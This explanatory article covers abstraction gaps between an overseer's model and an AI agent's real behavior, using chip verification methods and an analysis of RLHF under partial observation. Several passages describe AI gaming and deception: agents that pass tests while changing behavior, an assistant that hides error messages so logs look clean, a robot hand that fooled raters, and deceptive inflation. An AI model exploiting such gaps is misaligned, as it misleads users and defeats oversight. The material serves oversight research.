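# Abstraction gaps between an overseer's model of a task and an AI agent's actual behavior

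## What is an abstraction gap?

An abstraction gap is a difference in detail between a system and the model someone uses to judge it, when that difference can change the judgment. The idea applies to circuits, ordinary programs and AI systems.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on the user's behalf, for a tool that gives a quiz answer a point only if it matches the answer key character for character. The agent instead delivers a tool that scores by similarity of meaning. If the key has "Paris" and a contestant writes "the French capital", the delivered tool awards a point that exact matching would not. Every existing test still passes, because tests that compare identical or unrelated answers can come out the same under both rules. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, planted swaps like this in working code to test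 monitoring systems, so the example is constructed and isn't evidence of how often agents do this unprompted. To confirm that the swaps changed the code's behavior without the existing tests catching them, they required the old tests to pass before and after each change, and a new test aimed at the altered behavior to pass before it and fail after it.

The user who looks at the test results has a simple description of the program, a list of inputs with the outputs they should produce. That list is the reference model, the simpler description taken as correct, and the program is the implementation, the detailed thing being checked. Everything in the list is true, but it has no entry for paraphrases, and the verdict "this does what I asked" depends on them. If the agent had changed only some variable names, the list would have omitted that detail too, but the verdict would still have been correct,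 so there would be no gap in the sense used here.

### Omission relative to a purpose

Models are meant to leave things out. *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (Ecker, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), an account of how chip designers work, describes abstraction as reducing information while preserving the properties that matter "relative to a concern". Its example is a wire on a chip. An engineer who wants to know what a circuit computes can treat the wire as a perfect logical connection. An engineer worried about interference between neighboring wires needs a model of the electromagnetic field, which would take far too much computation to use for checking a truth table. Neither model is the true one. Ecker and colleagues suggest asking what a model preserves, what it omits or approximates, and for which analyses those omissions are acceptable. They treat the answers as a contract that covers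 the model's inputs and outputs, the state it keeps, the rules by which that state changes, the assumptions under which its results are meaningful, and the properties it guarantees. Relying on a model becomes dangerous when nobody has written this contract down.

Chips could not be designed without models that leave out detail. Designers mostly work at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes a circuit by what its registers, small stores of bits, hold at each tick of the clock. Ecker and colleagues give a rule of thumb that one line of RTL stands for 10 to 25 logic gates, 100 to 625 transistors and about 1,000 to 16,000 physical items. Nobody can analyze a whole chip at the physical level. Even with unlimited computing power, a reference model would still need to leave out detail, because a model as complicated as the circuit would be as hard to trust as the circuit.

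Omission does harm when the missing detail bears on the decision at hand, often because an assumption that made it safe to ignore has lapsed. RTL ignores how long signals take to travel within a clock cycle. For a simple path from one register to another, that is safe only while

$$T_{\text{clk}} \ge t_{\text{cq}} + t_{\text{comb}} + t_{\text{setup}} + t_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The clock period on the left must cover the time the sending register takes to output its value, the time the logic in between needs, the time the value must hold steady before the next tick, and a margin for clock irregularity. If the sum exceeds the clock period, the chip can fail even though the RTL simulation shows no errors. A better simulator won't help, because it can't recover an effect that the model leaves out. So engineers run a separate timing analysis to check the assumption.

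People who oversee AI agents also have to leave out details. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that nobody can take in a long sequence of decisions in full, so an oversight interface has to summarize the agent's goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions. But the reader usually has no test like the timing inequality for whether the summary is still safe to rely on.

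### State, time and specification

Mismatches between a reference model and an implementation take three forms, and one case can show several at once.

A mismatch of state arises when the two descriptions have different variables. For example, an eight-bit counter has eight output wires, each carrying 0 or 1, while its reference model has a single number from 0 to 255. To compare them, an engineer must specify which wire stands for which binary digit, and if the order is backwards, a correct counter will look broken. In large designs, even finding the matching variables takes work. *VeriPilot* (2026), which presents a debugging tool for circuit code, reports that reference models (which chip designers call golden models) often have a simpler structure than the circuit code (RTL), so the tool has to search for variables that match between the two. The difference is far bigger with an agent,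 because the state of the computer it works on includes every file and running process, while the user may see only a few lines of text.

The two descriptions can also differ in the size of their time steps. A reference model of a processor may advance one instruction at a time, while the circuit takes several clock cycles to execute each instruction. The register values during the intermediate cycles then have no counterpart in the reference model. Similarly, someone overseeing an agent often sees only the request and the finished result. If the agent deletes a folder partway through the job and restores it from a backup, both will look normal.

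Finally, there is a mismatch of specification when the two sides rely on different statements of what counts as correct. *FIXME* (2025), a benchmark for chip verification, describes the usual process, in which a document lists the requirements, a high-level program computes the expected outputs from them, and engineers compare the circuit's RTL code with that program. If whoever wrote the program misread a requirement, the circuit can match the program on every input and still be wrong because of a specification error, a fault in the reference itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI, with separate headings for defining a system's purpose and assessing whether the system works as specified. The quiz scorer is an example of this mismatch, since the user's request and the test suite disagreed about paraphrases.

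A good translation can relate wires to numbers, or clock cycles to instructions, but no translation can determine which of two statements of correctness is right. That requires finding out what the user wanted.

### Overseers, agents and training

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands and editing files, while a plain chatbot only replies. The overseer is the person, other AI model, or fixed procedure (such as a test suite) that judges the agent's behavior. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that the burden now falls almost entirely on users.

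Developers also use overseers' verdicts to train AI systems. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it does more of whatever earned a high score, called the reward. For most tasks nobody can write that score as a formula, so developers ask people to compare pairs of outputs and train a second model to predict which output people will prefer. This is called reward modeling. Training a system to earn a high score from this second model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers used RLHF for ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude. The second model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designers want.

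Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work is hard for the supervisor to evaluate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which covers systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". It adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) emphasizes training, specifically how to give accurate feedback on tasks too complex for a person to check directly.

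Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network, in the hope of judging a system by its internal workings as well as its outputs. An interpretability claim is also a simplified description, so there can be an abstraction gap between the claim and what the network actually does.

### Incompetence, noise and deception

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents do research on AI safety, and distinguishes three ways it could fail. The agents could sabotage the work. The agents and researchers together could fail to find a solution, and know it. Or the results could look compelling but contain systematic errors that nobody detects, leaving the researchers wrongly confident. An abstraction gap can produce this third outcome without sabotage.

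An agent can do bad work without there being an abstraction gap. If its code crashes, for example, the overseer knows the work is bad. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Some of the faults made the code fail the provided checks, while others did not. Participants readily identified the failures that the checks exposed, but resolved only 28 of the 71 faults that the checks did not catch. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses, even though the instructions had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

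The overseers' lack of skill was partly to blame. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, so skill matters a lot, though there were only seven advanced programmers and they still missed more than two in five. One test is whether a perfectly able judge, given only the same information, would still err. If so, the fault lies in the information. By this test, the passing checks left a gap. The participants could have closed it by reading the code on their screens, and whether they did depended on skill and effort.

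Noise is scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, break down the errors of AI models with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. To tell them apart they typically put each question to a model at least 30 times, and they observe that simply trying again often fixes failures of the scattered sort. The same split works for overseers. Take a reviewer who misjudges one program in ten at random. A majority vote of five such reviewers, erring independently, is wrong less than one time in a hundred. Now let all five judge the quiz scorer by its test results alone. They will all approve it, and so would fifty. A gap shows up as bias, which more votes of the same kind do not remove. (The converse fails: a reviewer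 who dislikes long answers is biased even with everything in view.)

Deception is harder to distinguish because the word has a loose sense and a strict one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call an output deceptive if it systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever the cause. They imagine a language model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce something plausible. It may have access to mixed evidence but have been trained in a way that rewarded agreeing with the user. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. For strategic deception, they require evidence that the model has an objective, internally represents that misleading the user advances it, and chooses its output on that basis. The sentence alone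 can't provide this evidence, because it is the same in all three cases. *AI Deception* (2025) makes a related distinction between deception and uneven performance that comes from limited ability or a change in the kind of input.

An abstraction gap implies nothing about motive, since even circuits have them. But a gap leaves room for deception, especially by omission, which researchers rarely test for. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for fabricated content but only 18% test for omission. Omission is awkward to test because someone first has to specify what the system should have said.

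These failures can also reinforce one another. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. The installation fails, which is incompetence. The user sees only the log and cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or left the system untouched, which is a gap. If the user interprets a clean log optimistically, their feedback favors the runs with hidden errors, and training makes the hiding more common. The result looks like a lie, even though the assistant need not intend to mislead. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect in AI-written research, where training for human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. This is a reason to worry more about gaps in AI training than in chip design, because flaws outside a chip's reference model are usually accidental, while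 a trained agent may have a flaw because the overseer could not see it.

### Four cases side by side

The same description can serve as both an implementation and a reference model. According to *TheHuzz* (2022), the chip industry usually tests the RTL against a software model, then tests the gate-level design and the finished chip against the adjacent level. A reward model similarly has both roles, since it imitates people's judgments and then becomes the standard for the agent.

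A comparison also needs a map between the two sides. Melham (1987), in *Abstraction mechanisms for hardware verification*, argued that techniques for proving hardware correct must use mechanisms that relate descriptions at different levels of detail. Chip designers can write this map as a refinement map, a function that translates states of the circuit into states of the reference. When the comparison relies on human feedback, much of the map is in a person's mind rather than written down.

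| Case | Reference model | Implementation | Map between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Golden model, often a software program | RTL description of the circuit | Refinement map from register contents to states of the golden model |
| Human feedback | The rater's picture of what the agent did | The agent's full run | What the rater gets to see, and how the rater interprets it |
| Reward | Proxy reward used in training | The trained agent's behavior | The features of behavior that enter the score |
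| Interpretability claim | Simple causal model of the computation | The trained network | Assignment of the network's internal values to the simple model's variables |

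## How do engineers check a chip against a simpler model of it?

Engineers compare a circuit with its reference model in two ways. In simulation, they run both on the same inputs and look for differences. In formal equivalence checking, they use software to prove that no legal input produces a difference.

Simulation tests a chip only on the inputs that someone tries, so it can miss rare faults. A computer can quickly test all of the roughly 65,000 pairs of 8-bit numbers, but testing all 2<sup>64</sup> pairs of 32-bit numbers would take more than 580 years at a billion pairs a second. In *QiMeng-TheoremV*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the division fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. Simulation missed the fault, which led to a costly recall.

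A proof can cover every input at once, but it requires an exact definition of "the same" for a chip and a model that differ in almost every detail.

### What has to agree

Ecker and colleagues write the goal of an equivalence check like this:

$$\forall x \in D:\ \text{obs}(H, x) = \text{obs}(L, m(x))$$

*H* is the reference model and *L* is the implementation. *D* is the set of legal inputs, the ones the circuit has to handle. The function *m* translates an input for the reference into signals on the circuit's wires. The observation function, *obs*, keeps the behavior that matters, such as the final output, and drops the rest, such as intermediate values. The choice of *D* and *obs* therefore determines which faults the check can find.

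This formula compares whole runs. A processor may run for months, so engineers usually check one step at a time, and for that they need a refinement map *r* from circuit states to reference states. Write *C*(*s*) for the circuit's state one clock tick after *s*, and *A*(*w*) for the reference's state one step after *w*. The basic condition is

$$r(C(s)) = A(r(s))$$

Running the circuit for one step and then translating its state into a state of the reference model must give the same result as translating first and then running the reference model for one step. If the two start in matching states and this condition holds at every step, they will always match.

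Most circuits break this condition for a harmless reason: they need many ticks to do what the reference does in one step. In the meantime the translated state stays put, which engineers call stuttering. Jain and Manolios (2017), in *An Efficient Runtime Validation Framework based on the Theory of Refinement*, give a version that permits it. On each tick, either the condition above holds, or

$$r(C(s)) = r(s) \ \text{ and } \ \text{rank}(C(s)) < \text{rank}(s)$$

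The rank is a whole number, zero or above, that the engineer assigns to each circuit state. It must fall each time the circuit stutters, and because it can't go below zero, the stuttering has to end. Without this requirement, a circuit that froze on the first tick would pass, because its translated state would never change and so would never be wrong.

### Worked example: the greatest common divisor

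Suppose a circuit has to find the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. The reference returns it in one step. The circuit has two registers, *x* and *y*, which start with the inputs *a* and *b*. On each tick it subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Once the two are equal, it raises a "done" flag on the next tick and outputs *x*. With inputs 15 and 4, it runs as follows:

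| Tick | *x* | *y* | Rank (*x* + *y*) | Reference state under the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4 | 19 | waiting on (15, 4) |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 15 | waiting on (15, 4) |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 11 | waiting on (15, 4) |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | waiting on (15, 4) |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | waiting on (15, 4) |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | waiting on (15, 4) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | waiting on (15, 4) |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | not needed | finished with 1 |

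While the flag is down, the map gives "waiting on (*a*, *b*)". Once it is up, the map gives "finished with *x*". But the circuit overwrites its inputs, so the registers alone don't determine *a* and *b*. Registers holding 3 and 4, for example, could have started from (15, 4) or (11, 4). The engineer therefore adds two variables to the description of the circuit, called history variables, that record *a* and *b* and affect nothing else. Lamport recalls in a note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* that history variables were not enough for a simple example, so he introduced prophecy variables, which predict later steps. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The existence of refinement mappings*, proved that, under reasonable assumptions, adding auxiliary variables to a correct implementation can always make a refinement map possible.

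The six subtractions are stuttering steps, and each lowers the rank. On the last tick the reference moves to "finished with gcd(*a*, *b*)", so the circuit had better hold that number in *x*. The proof that it does rests on an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every tick preserves:

$$\gcd(x, y) = \gcd(a, b)$$

Subtracting *y* from *x* preserves their greatest common divisor because any number that divides both *x* and *y* also divides *x* − *y*, and any number that divides both *x* − *y* and *y* also divides *x*. The circuit finishes only when *x* = *y*, and the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number. Engineers can therefore show that the output is right for every pair of positive inputs without testing any of them.

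Without the invariant, the check would reject this correct circuit. A solver that may start from any state could pick one where both registers hold 7 and the remembered inputs are 15 and 4. From there the circuit outputs 7. No real run reaches that state, and the invariant excludes it.

The inputs have to be positive because, given 6 and 0, the circuit subtracts 0 from 6 forever. The rank stops falling, so the check fails. The engineer can then repair the circuit or declare zero an illegal input, but if zero is illegal, someone else has to make sure the circuit never receives it.

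A faulty circuit that always stops after two subtractions can still return some right answers. On (12, 8) it passes through (4, 8) to (4, 4) and returns 4. On (9, 6) it passes through (3, 6) to (3, 3) and returns 3. A tester who tried only those pairs would approve the circuit. But on (15, 4) it stops at (7, 4) and returns 7, when the answer is 1. The invariant still holds there, since gcd(7, 4) is 1. The proof fails at the next line, which needs *x* = *y*, because the circuit stopped before the two numbers were equal.

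Engineers need to check the map as carefully as the circuit, because a badly designed map could hide this fault. If the map computed the finished state from the remembered inputs instead of reading *x*, the faulty circuit would pass the check for every input, because the map itself would supply the right answer.

Engineers also use stuttering to compare two circuits. *SE3*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, compares a divisor circuit that has two subtractors with one that has a single subtractor and sometimes has to spend a tick swapping its numbers. Starting from (6, 10), the first takes three ticks and the second takes six. The paper's tool ignores repeated states and checks that the remaining ones are the same. It found the linking invariant by itself, which is that both circuits hold the same two numbers at matching moments, in the same or swapped order. The proof took half a second for 32-bit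 numbers. An older tool, Kairos, took 163 seconds for 5-bit numbers and did not get past that size, though it was faster at exposing a broken variant in which doubling a number could overflow its register.

### Timing that the reference cannot express

The correct circuit needs two subtractions for (12, 8) and six for (15, 4), while the reference takes one step for either pair. The reference has no variable for elapsed ticks, and the rule that permits stuttering is designed to ignore them. The circuit therefore leaks information through its timing even though the proof is sound. Suppose one input is 15 and the other is a secret number from 1 to 15. Someone who sees the answer 1 can narrow the secret to eight candidates, and if they also time the circuit and infer six subtractions, they can narrow it to two, 4 and 11.

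Processors can leak information through side channels, which are physical effects such as timing and power use. The usual reference for a processor is its instruction set architecture, which describes what each instruction does to the registers and memory that a programmer can see. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts executing instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, leaving the visible registers as the architecture requires. But the discarded instructions may have loaded data into the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can later work out which data by timing memory accesses. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, read secrets this way. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) describes such side effects as "invisible" at the level of the instruction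 set.

One remedy is to add the missing observable to the reference model. A leakage contract does this by recording what each instruction may reveal when it executes. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) explains that a contract might expose the memory address of every load and store to account for the cache. The processor satisfies the contract if an attacker learns no more from the hardware than from those records. Programmers can then use the contract, instead of studying the circuit, to check whether their code leaks secrets. A contract for the divisor circuit could expose the number of subtractions. Alternatively, the designer could make every run last as long as the worst case, 254 subtractions for 8-bit inputs, so that the contract would not need to expose anything.

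Contracts are hard to write by hand because the writer has to understand every optimization in the processor. The *Synthesis* paper reports that an earlier automatic method could miss leaks, and it presents a method that derives contracts from the RTL and guarantees that no leaks are missed. The guarantee holds only for a particular model of the attacker, so a contract about the cache doesn't cover leaks through power consumption.

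### Maps for processors

A pipelined processor works on several instructions at once, like an assembly line. At any given tick some of them are half done, so its registers may match no state of a reference that executes one instruction at a time. Burch and Dill (1994), in *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control*, map the circuit's state to a reference state by flushing the pipeline, which means feeding in no new instructions, letting the unfinished ones complete, and keeping only the registers and memory that programmers can see. They check that flushing and then executing an instruction in the reference gives the same state as executing it in the circuit and then flushing. Many methods accept any map that makes the two results match, but Burch and Dill require this one, which leaves less room for a map that makes a faulty circuit look correct. Their check covers only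 the control logic and assumes the arithmetic units are correct.

Engineers can also test the same condition in simulation. Jain and Manolios ran a small pipelined processor alongside its reference and tested the condition at every tick. They planted 25 errors, and four ordinary programs, such as one that copies an array, exposed 18 of them. Three of the remaining seven only made the processor pause unnecessarily, which slows it down but never gives a wrong result. The other four were real faults that those programs did not trigger, so a simulation can miss faults even when the condition defines exactly what counts as a failure.

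Modern chips also contain accelerators, circuits dedicated to one job such as encryption, which have no instruction set to serve as a reference. Instruction-level abstraction creates one by treating each command that an accelerator accepts as an instruction. In *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues define eight instructions for an encryption accelerator: six read or write its settings, one starts the encryption, and one checks whether it has finished. Engineers can then check one instruction at a time. The researchers also applied the method to Rocket, a processor for the open RISC-V instruction set, with a separate matching rule for each part of the state. Registers, for instance, must agree whenever an instruction completes. They found that the instructions for returning from an interruption set certain status bits to 0 when the specification requires 1, and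 Rocket's developers fixed the error. For ordinary instructions, they could not complete a full proof. After 86 hours they had ruled out any other mismatch within 40 clock cycles, but an instruction that waits on slow memory can take longer.

Path predicate abstraction relaxes the matching further. In *Formal RTL Sign-off with Abstract Models*, Deutschmann, Ayoub and colleagues describe an abstract model with a few important states and operations that lead from one to the next. An operation may last many ticks. For the divisor circuit, the important states would be "waiting" and "finished", and the whole run of subtractions would be one operation. The states in between need no counterpart in the abstract model. Engineers turn each operation into a property that starts and ends in an important state. Together these properties cover everything the abstract model can do, so anything proved about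 the model's function also holds for the circuit. The method takes labor because someone has to work out which register values make up each important state. Deutschmann and colleagues automate much of this by having a formal tool test, bit by bit, whether a given operation always leaves that bit at 0 or always at 1.

### Telling a false alarm from a real fault

Huang and colleagues found the invariants for Rocket by studying false alarms. They first let the solver start the processor in any state, and it returned counterexamples that began in states the processor can never reach. Each counterexample helped them identify an invariant they had to add.

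Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues had earlier turned this sort of learning into an automatic loop in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. A circuit with 500 one-bit stores has up to 2<sup>500</sup> states, too many to check one by one, so they sort the states into groups and check a small model in which each group is a single state. The small model can move from one group to another whenever at least one state in the first can move to a state in the second. It therefore has all the behaviors of the original and usually some extra ones. If a property holds on every path through the small model, it also holds on every path through the original, but a path that violates the property may exist only in the small model.

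One example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that the light always turns red again. The small model groups green and yellow together as "go". Since green can move to yellow, "go" can move to "go", so the small model allows the light to stay on "go" forever. The tool tests this counterexample by trying to follow the same path in the original design. There the light must turn red after yellow, so no real path matches and the counterexample is spurious. The tool then splits the "go" group and checks again. If a real path had matched, the tool would have reported a fault along with the steps that produce it.

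The team used this loop to find a subtle error in a Fujitsu design that their existing model checkers could not handle. The design had about 500 latches (one-bit stores), and finding the error took three rounds of splitting. Finding the best split in each round is intractable, so the team settled for a good one.

In *Reveal*, Andraus, Liffiton and Sakallah applied the loop to processor designs. Their tool replaces arithmetic units with symbols, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This discards enough detail to cause some false alarms. In one, an instruction register held all zeros while six of its bits encoded the number 4, the code for a branch instruction. The tool checked that scenario against the real bits, found it impossible, and recorded a general rule that a register of zeros has no nonzero part. On one correct processor, the versions that recorded such rules finished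 in under two seconds, while a version that ruled out a single counterexample at a time was still unfinished after ten minutes and more than 1,500 rounds.

Another alarm revealed a real error in a small microcontroller. An adder had a carry input that nothing drove, so it could be 0 or 1, and a 1 made the sum too high. The designer acknowledged the problem and explained that his simulations had assumed a 0, so running more of them under that assumption would not have exposed it.

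Grouping states only adds behaviors to the model, so a check can raise false alarms but can't miss a violation of the property. Most summaries that people use to oversee an AI agent leave out behaviors, so finding no violation in a summary is much weaker evidence that there was none.

### Intermediate models: TheoremV

When a circuit and its reference work very differently, proving them equivalent can be too hard even for good tools. Vardi (2007) wrote in *Formal Techniques for SystemC Verification* that no technology then available could formally establish that a high-level model of a processor's internal design was equivalent to its RTL. Russinoff (2020) reports in *Formal Verification of Arithmetic RTL* that commercial equivalence checkers tend to fail unless the circuit is fairly simple or closely resembles the reference. Even small differences can make a check much slower. When he replaced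 one part of an adder model with a more transparent algorithm for the same job, the check went from 2 minutes to 22.

Russinoff's solution, first developed at Intel and later used regularly at Arm, was to write a third model by hand. This model is close enough to the circuit for an equivalence checker to compare the two, and simple enough for a person to prove correct against a formal specification. For Arm's floating-point units, it is about 85% shorter than the circuit code, but writing it takes considerable effort.

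TheoremV, which Cao and colleagues presented in November 2026, has language-model agents write the intermediate models and the proofs. The agents work in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The clearest case is a floating-point divider from XiangShan, an open-source processor. The reference, a C program called SoftFloat, divides two whole numbers in a single operation and rounds the result. The circuit does something more like long division, choosing the digits of the quotient over many ticks. To go faster, it stores the remainder in two pieces and keeps two candidate quotients. Nothing in the reference corresponds to any of this, so the agents build a chain:

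$$\text{circuit} \equiv \text{IR}_{\text{SRT}} \equiv \text{IR}_{754} \equiv \text{reference}$$

The model IR<sub>SRT</sub>, named after the division method, does the same long division with ordinary whole numbers, a remainder *W* and a quotient *q*. Each round produces two base-4 digits, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, and updates the quotient:

$$q \leftarrow 16q + 4d_1 + d_2$$

The agents link the circuit to this model by proving that decoding the circuit's registers gives *W* and *q* at the start, and that every round preserves this match. The proof uses a refinement map and an invariant, as in the divisor example. The model IR<sub>754</sub> specifies the result required by the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, which is the exact quotient, correctly rounded, but not an algorithm for computing it. The agents prove that the long division produces this result and, separately,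 that SoftFloat does. Together, these proofs show that the circuit and SoftFloat give identical output bits.

The agents build such a chain by trial and error. A main agent reads the circuit and the reference and proposes intermediate models. Every model is a runnable program, so the agent can filter out bad ones in seconds by feeding random inputs to neighboring models and comparing the outputs. Other agents start the slower proofs only after this filtering, working in parallel on one link each. If a link is too hard to prove, the main agent adds another model between the two it connects. For a unit that multiplies and adds in one operation, the agent's first model of the floating-point standard contained four mistakes about edge cases, which a million random tests exposed before any agent attempted a proof.

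When a proof attempt produces a counterexample, the main agent looks for the cause by running the circuit and the reference on a legal input that should reproduce the discrepancy. If the two agree and only the intermediate model differs, the model is wrong and needs revision. The model is also wrong if the counterexample starts from a state that no legal input can reach. If the circuit and the reference disagree, TheoremV reports a mismatch in the design.

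This arrangement means nobody has to trust the intermediate models. The final theorem is about the circuit and the reference, so a bad intermediate model can only stop the proof from going through. People do have to trust the translations of the circuit and the reference into Lean, which Cao and colleagues checked by testing them against standard simulators and the original programs.

They tried the system on six designs, using a DeepSeek model, and compared it with a commercial equivalence checker and with the same agents working without intermediate models:

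| Design | Commercial checker | Agents without intermediate models | TheoremV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | 25 seconds | 8 h 51 min | 8 h 03 min |
| Multiplier | over 24 h | 8 h 34 min | 7 h 58 min |
| Divider | over 24 h | 20 h 34 min | 10 h 46 min |
| Multiply-and-add unit | over 24 h | over 48 h | 29 h 39 min |
| Matrix unit (NVIDIA) | over 24 h | 10 h 01 min | 6 h 48 min |
| PicoRV32 processor | cannot express the task | over 24 h | 12 h 59 min |

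"Over" means the attempt hit its time limit. Intermediate models helped most where the circuit and reference differed most. For the multiplier, they saved about half an hour but used more text. For the adder, the commercial tool was about a thousand times faster. The proof for the multiply-and-add unit is 170,923 lines long, far more than anyone would write by hand.

PicoRV32 is a small RISC-V processor that takes several ticks to complete an instruction, while the official RISC-V specification describes each instruction as a single step. To compare the two, the agents used a model that completes one instruction per tick. They got stuck trying to prove that the FENCE instruction, which keeps memory operations in order, leaves the registers unchanged. Under the specification, processors should ignore a reserved field in this instruction, but PicoRV32 treated the field as a register number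 and wrote zero to that register. For example, if a two-instruction program puts 5 in register 1 and then executes a FENCE whose reserved field holds 1, the register should still hold 5, but PicoRV32 changes it to 0. Normal programs would never reveal the problem because they set the field to zero, and writing to register 0 has no effect on a RISC-V processor.

Cao and colleagues also list PicoRV32 among the designs they proved equivalent to the specification. Both results can hold only if the theorem covers a repaired processor or excludes the offending instructions, and Cao and colleagues do not specify which in the paper. The system handles only circuits that run on a single clock.

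### What a passed check leaves open

The reference may be wrong. Russinoff observes that engineers usually trust a golden model solely because it has passed tests, without formally verifying it. Jain and Manolios cite an industry survey that traced more than 40% of functional flaws to incomplete or incorrect specifications. A third description gives some protection against such errors. The divider proof in TheoremV shows that SoftFloat agrees with a separate statement of the IEEE standard, so an error would go unnoticed only if it occurred in both.

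A check can also wrongly pass a design if the limits on legal inputs or states are wrong. In *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking*, Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues show how this happens at the chip company AMD. For speed, AMD's tools compare the logic between one set of registers and the next and assume that the registers can hold any value. This causes false alarms about impossible values, so designers add constraints to rule those values out. In a toy circuit, a four-bit register always has exactly one bit set to 1, and the output should copy the register. A faulty version inverts every bit. Suppose a designer adds the constraint that the register holds 0000. The original design outputs 1111 for unexpected values, and the faulty version also outputs 1111 because it inverts 0000. The tool declares the two circuits equivalent after comparing them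 only in a state that never occurs, though the faulty version is wrong in all four states that do. AMD's engineers therefore use a separate tool to prove that the constraints hold.

The observation function may leave out something that matters to some users, such as timing. The needless pauses in Jain and Manolios's processor did not count as functional failures. For most purposes they aren't, but in a car's braking system a late answer might be as bad as a wrong one.

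Finally, engineers often check a list of properties instead of full equivalence, and the list may be incomplete. For the divisor circuit, a natural property is that the output divides both inputs, but a circuit that always returns 1 also satisfies it. The list also needs to require that no larger number divides both inputs, and a person who reads only the first property may not notice that anything is missing.

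## What can feedback teach when the overseer misreads the behavior?

When people rate an AI agent's behavior, the training algorithm receives their ratings but no record of what they thought they saw.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early form of RLHF in which people chose between short video clips of simulated robots. About 900 choices taught one robot to do a backflip. But a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover in front of it instead, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

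They changed what the overseers could see. Another option is to keep the feedback and correct for the misunderstanding. An algorithm with a record that people thought the hand was holding the object would not have to conclude that they like hands that hover in front of things. How much it could infer instead can be calculated exactly, at least in a simple model of the overseer.

### How ordinary training goes wrong

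Earlier analyses of RLHF assumed that people see everything the agent does. Lang and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2024. In their model, a run of the agent is a sequence of states, and the person sees only a sequence of observations, such as a log. From the log the person forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each run that might have happened, and scores the log by the average value of those runs. The chance that the person prefers one log to another depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

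$$P(\text{prefers the first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

The number β measures how consistently the person chooses. If β is 1, the person picks the higher-scoring log 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and picks each log half the time when the scores are equal. An algorithm can therefore work out every difference in scores from enough comparisons. Real people don't follow the formula this closely. Lang and colleagues regard it as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

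Write *G* for the true value of a run to the person, and *G*<sub>obs</sub> for the value the person assigns after seeing the log. Ordinary RLHF trains the agent to maximize *G*<sub>obs</sub>. Now let *E*<sup>+</sup> be the average amount by which the person overrates an agent's runs, and *E*<sup>−</sup> the average amount by which the person underrates them. For any agent,

$$\text{average } G_{\text{obs}} - \text{average } G = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

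Suppose training produces an agent that looks better than the best agent but performs worse. Its apparent performance minus its actual performance is then larger than the best agent's. Compared with the best agent, either the person overrates the trained agent more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the person underrates it less, which they call overjustification. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever a given run always produces the same log.

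The assistant that hides error messages is an example of deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification is a hypothetical assistant that has to install NumPy, a Python library. By default, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. If the person suspects that a missing message means the assistant skipped the installation, training favors a verbose setting that fills the log with details. The person is then better informed but worse off, because they would rather not read those details.

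In a related result, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent capable enough to learn the pattern in the errors an evaluator makes during training will generalize in undesirable ways.

A person can't be expected to have beliefs about every possible run. Even a computer with only 20 on-off settings could pass through 2<sup>200</sup> different sequences of states in ten steps. Lang and colleagues suggested that practical work should model what people expect about the features they care about, rather than their beliefs about whole runs.

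### Actual features and believed features

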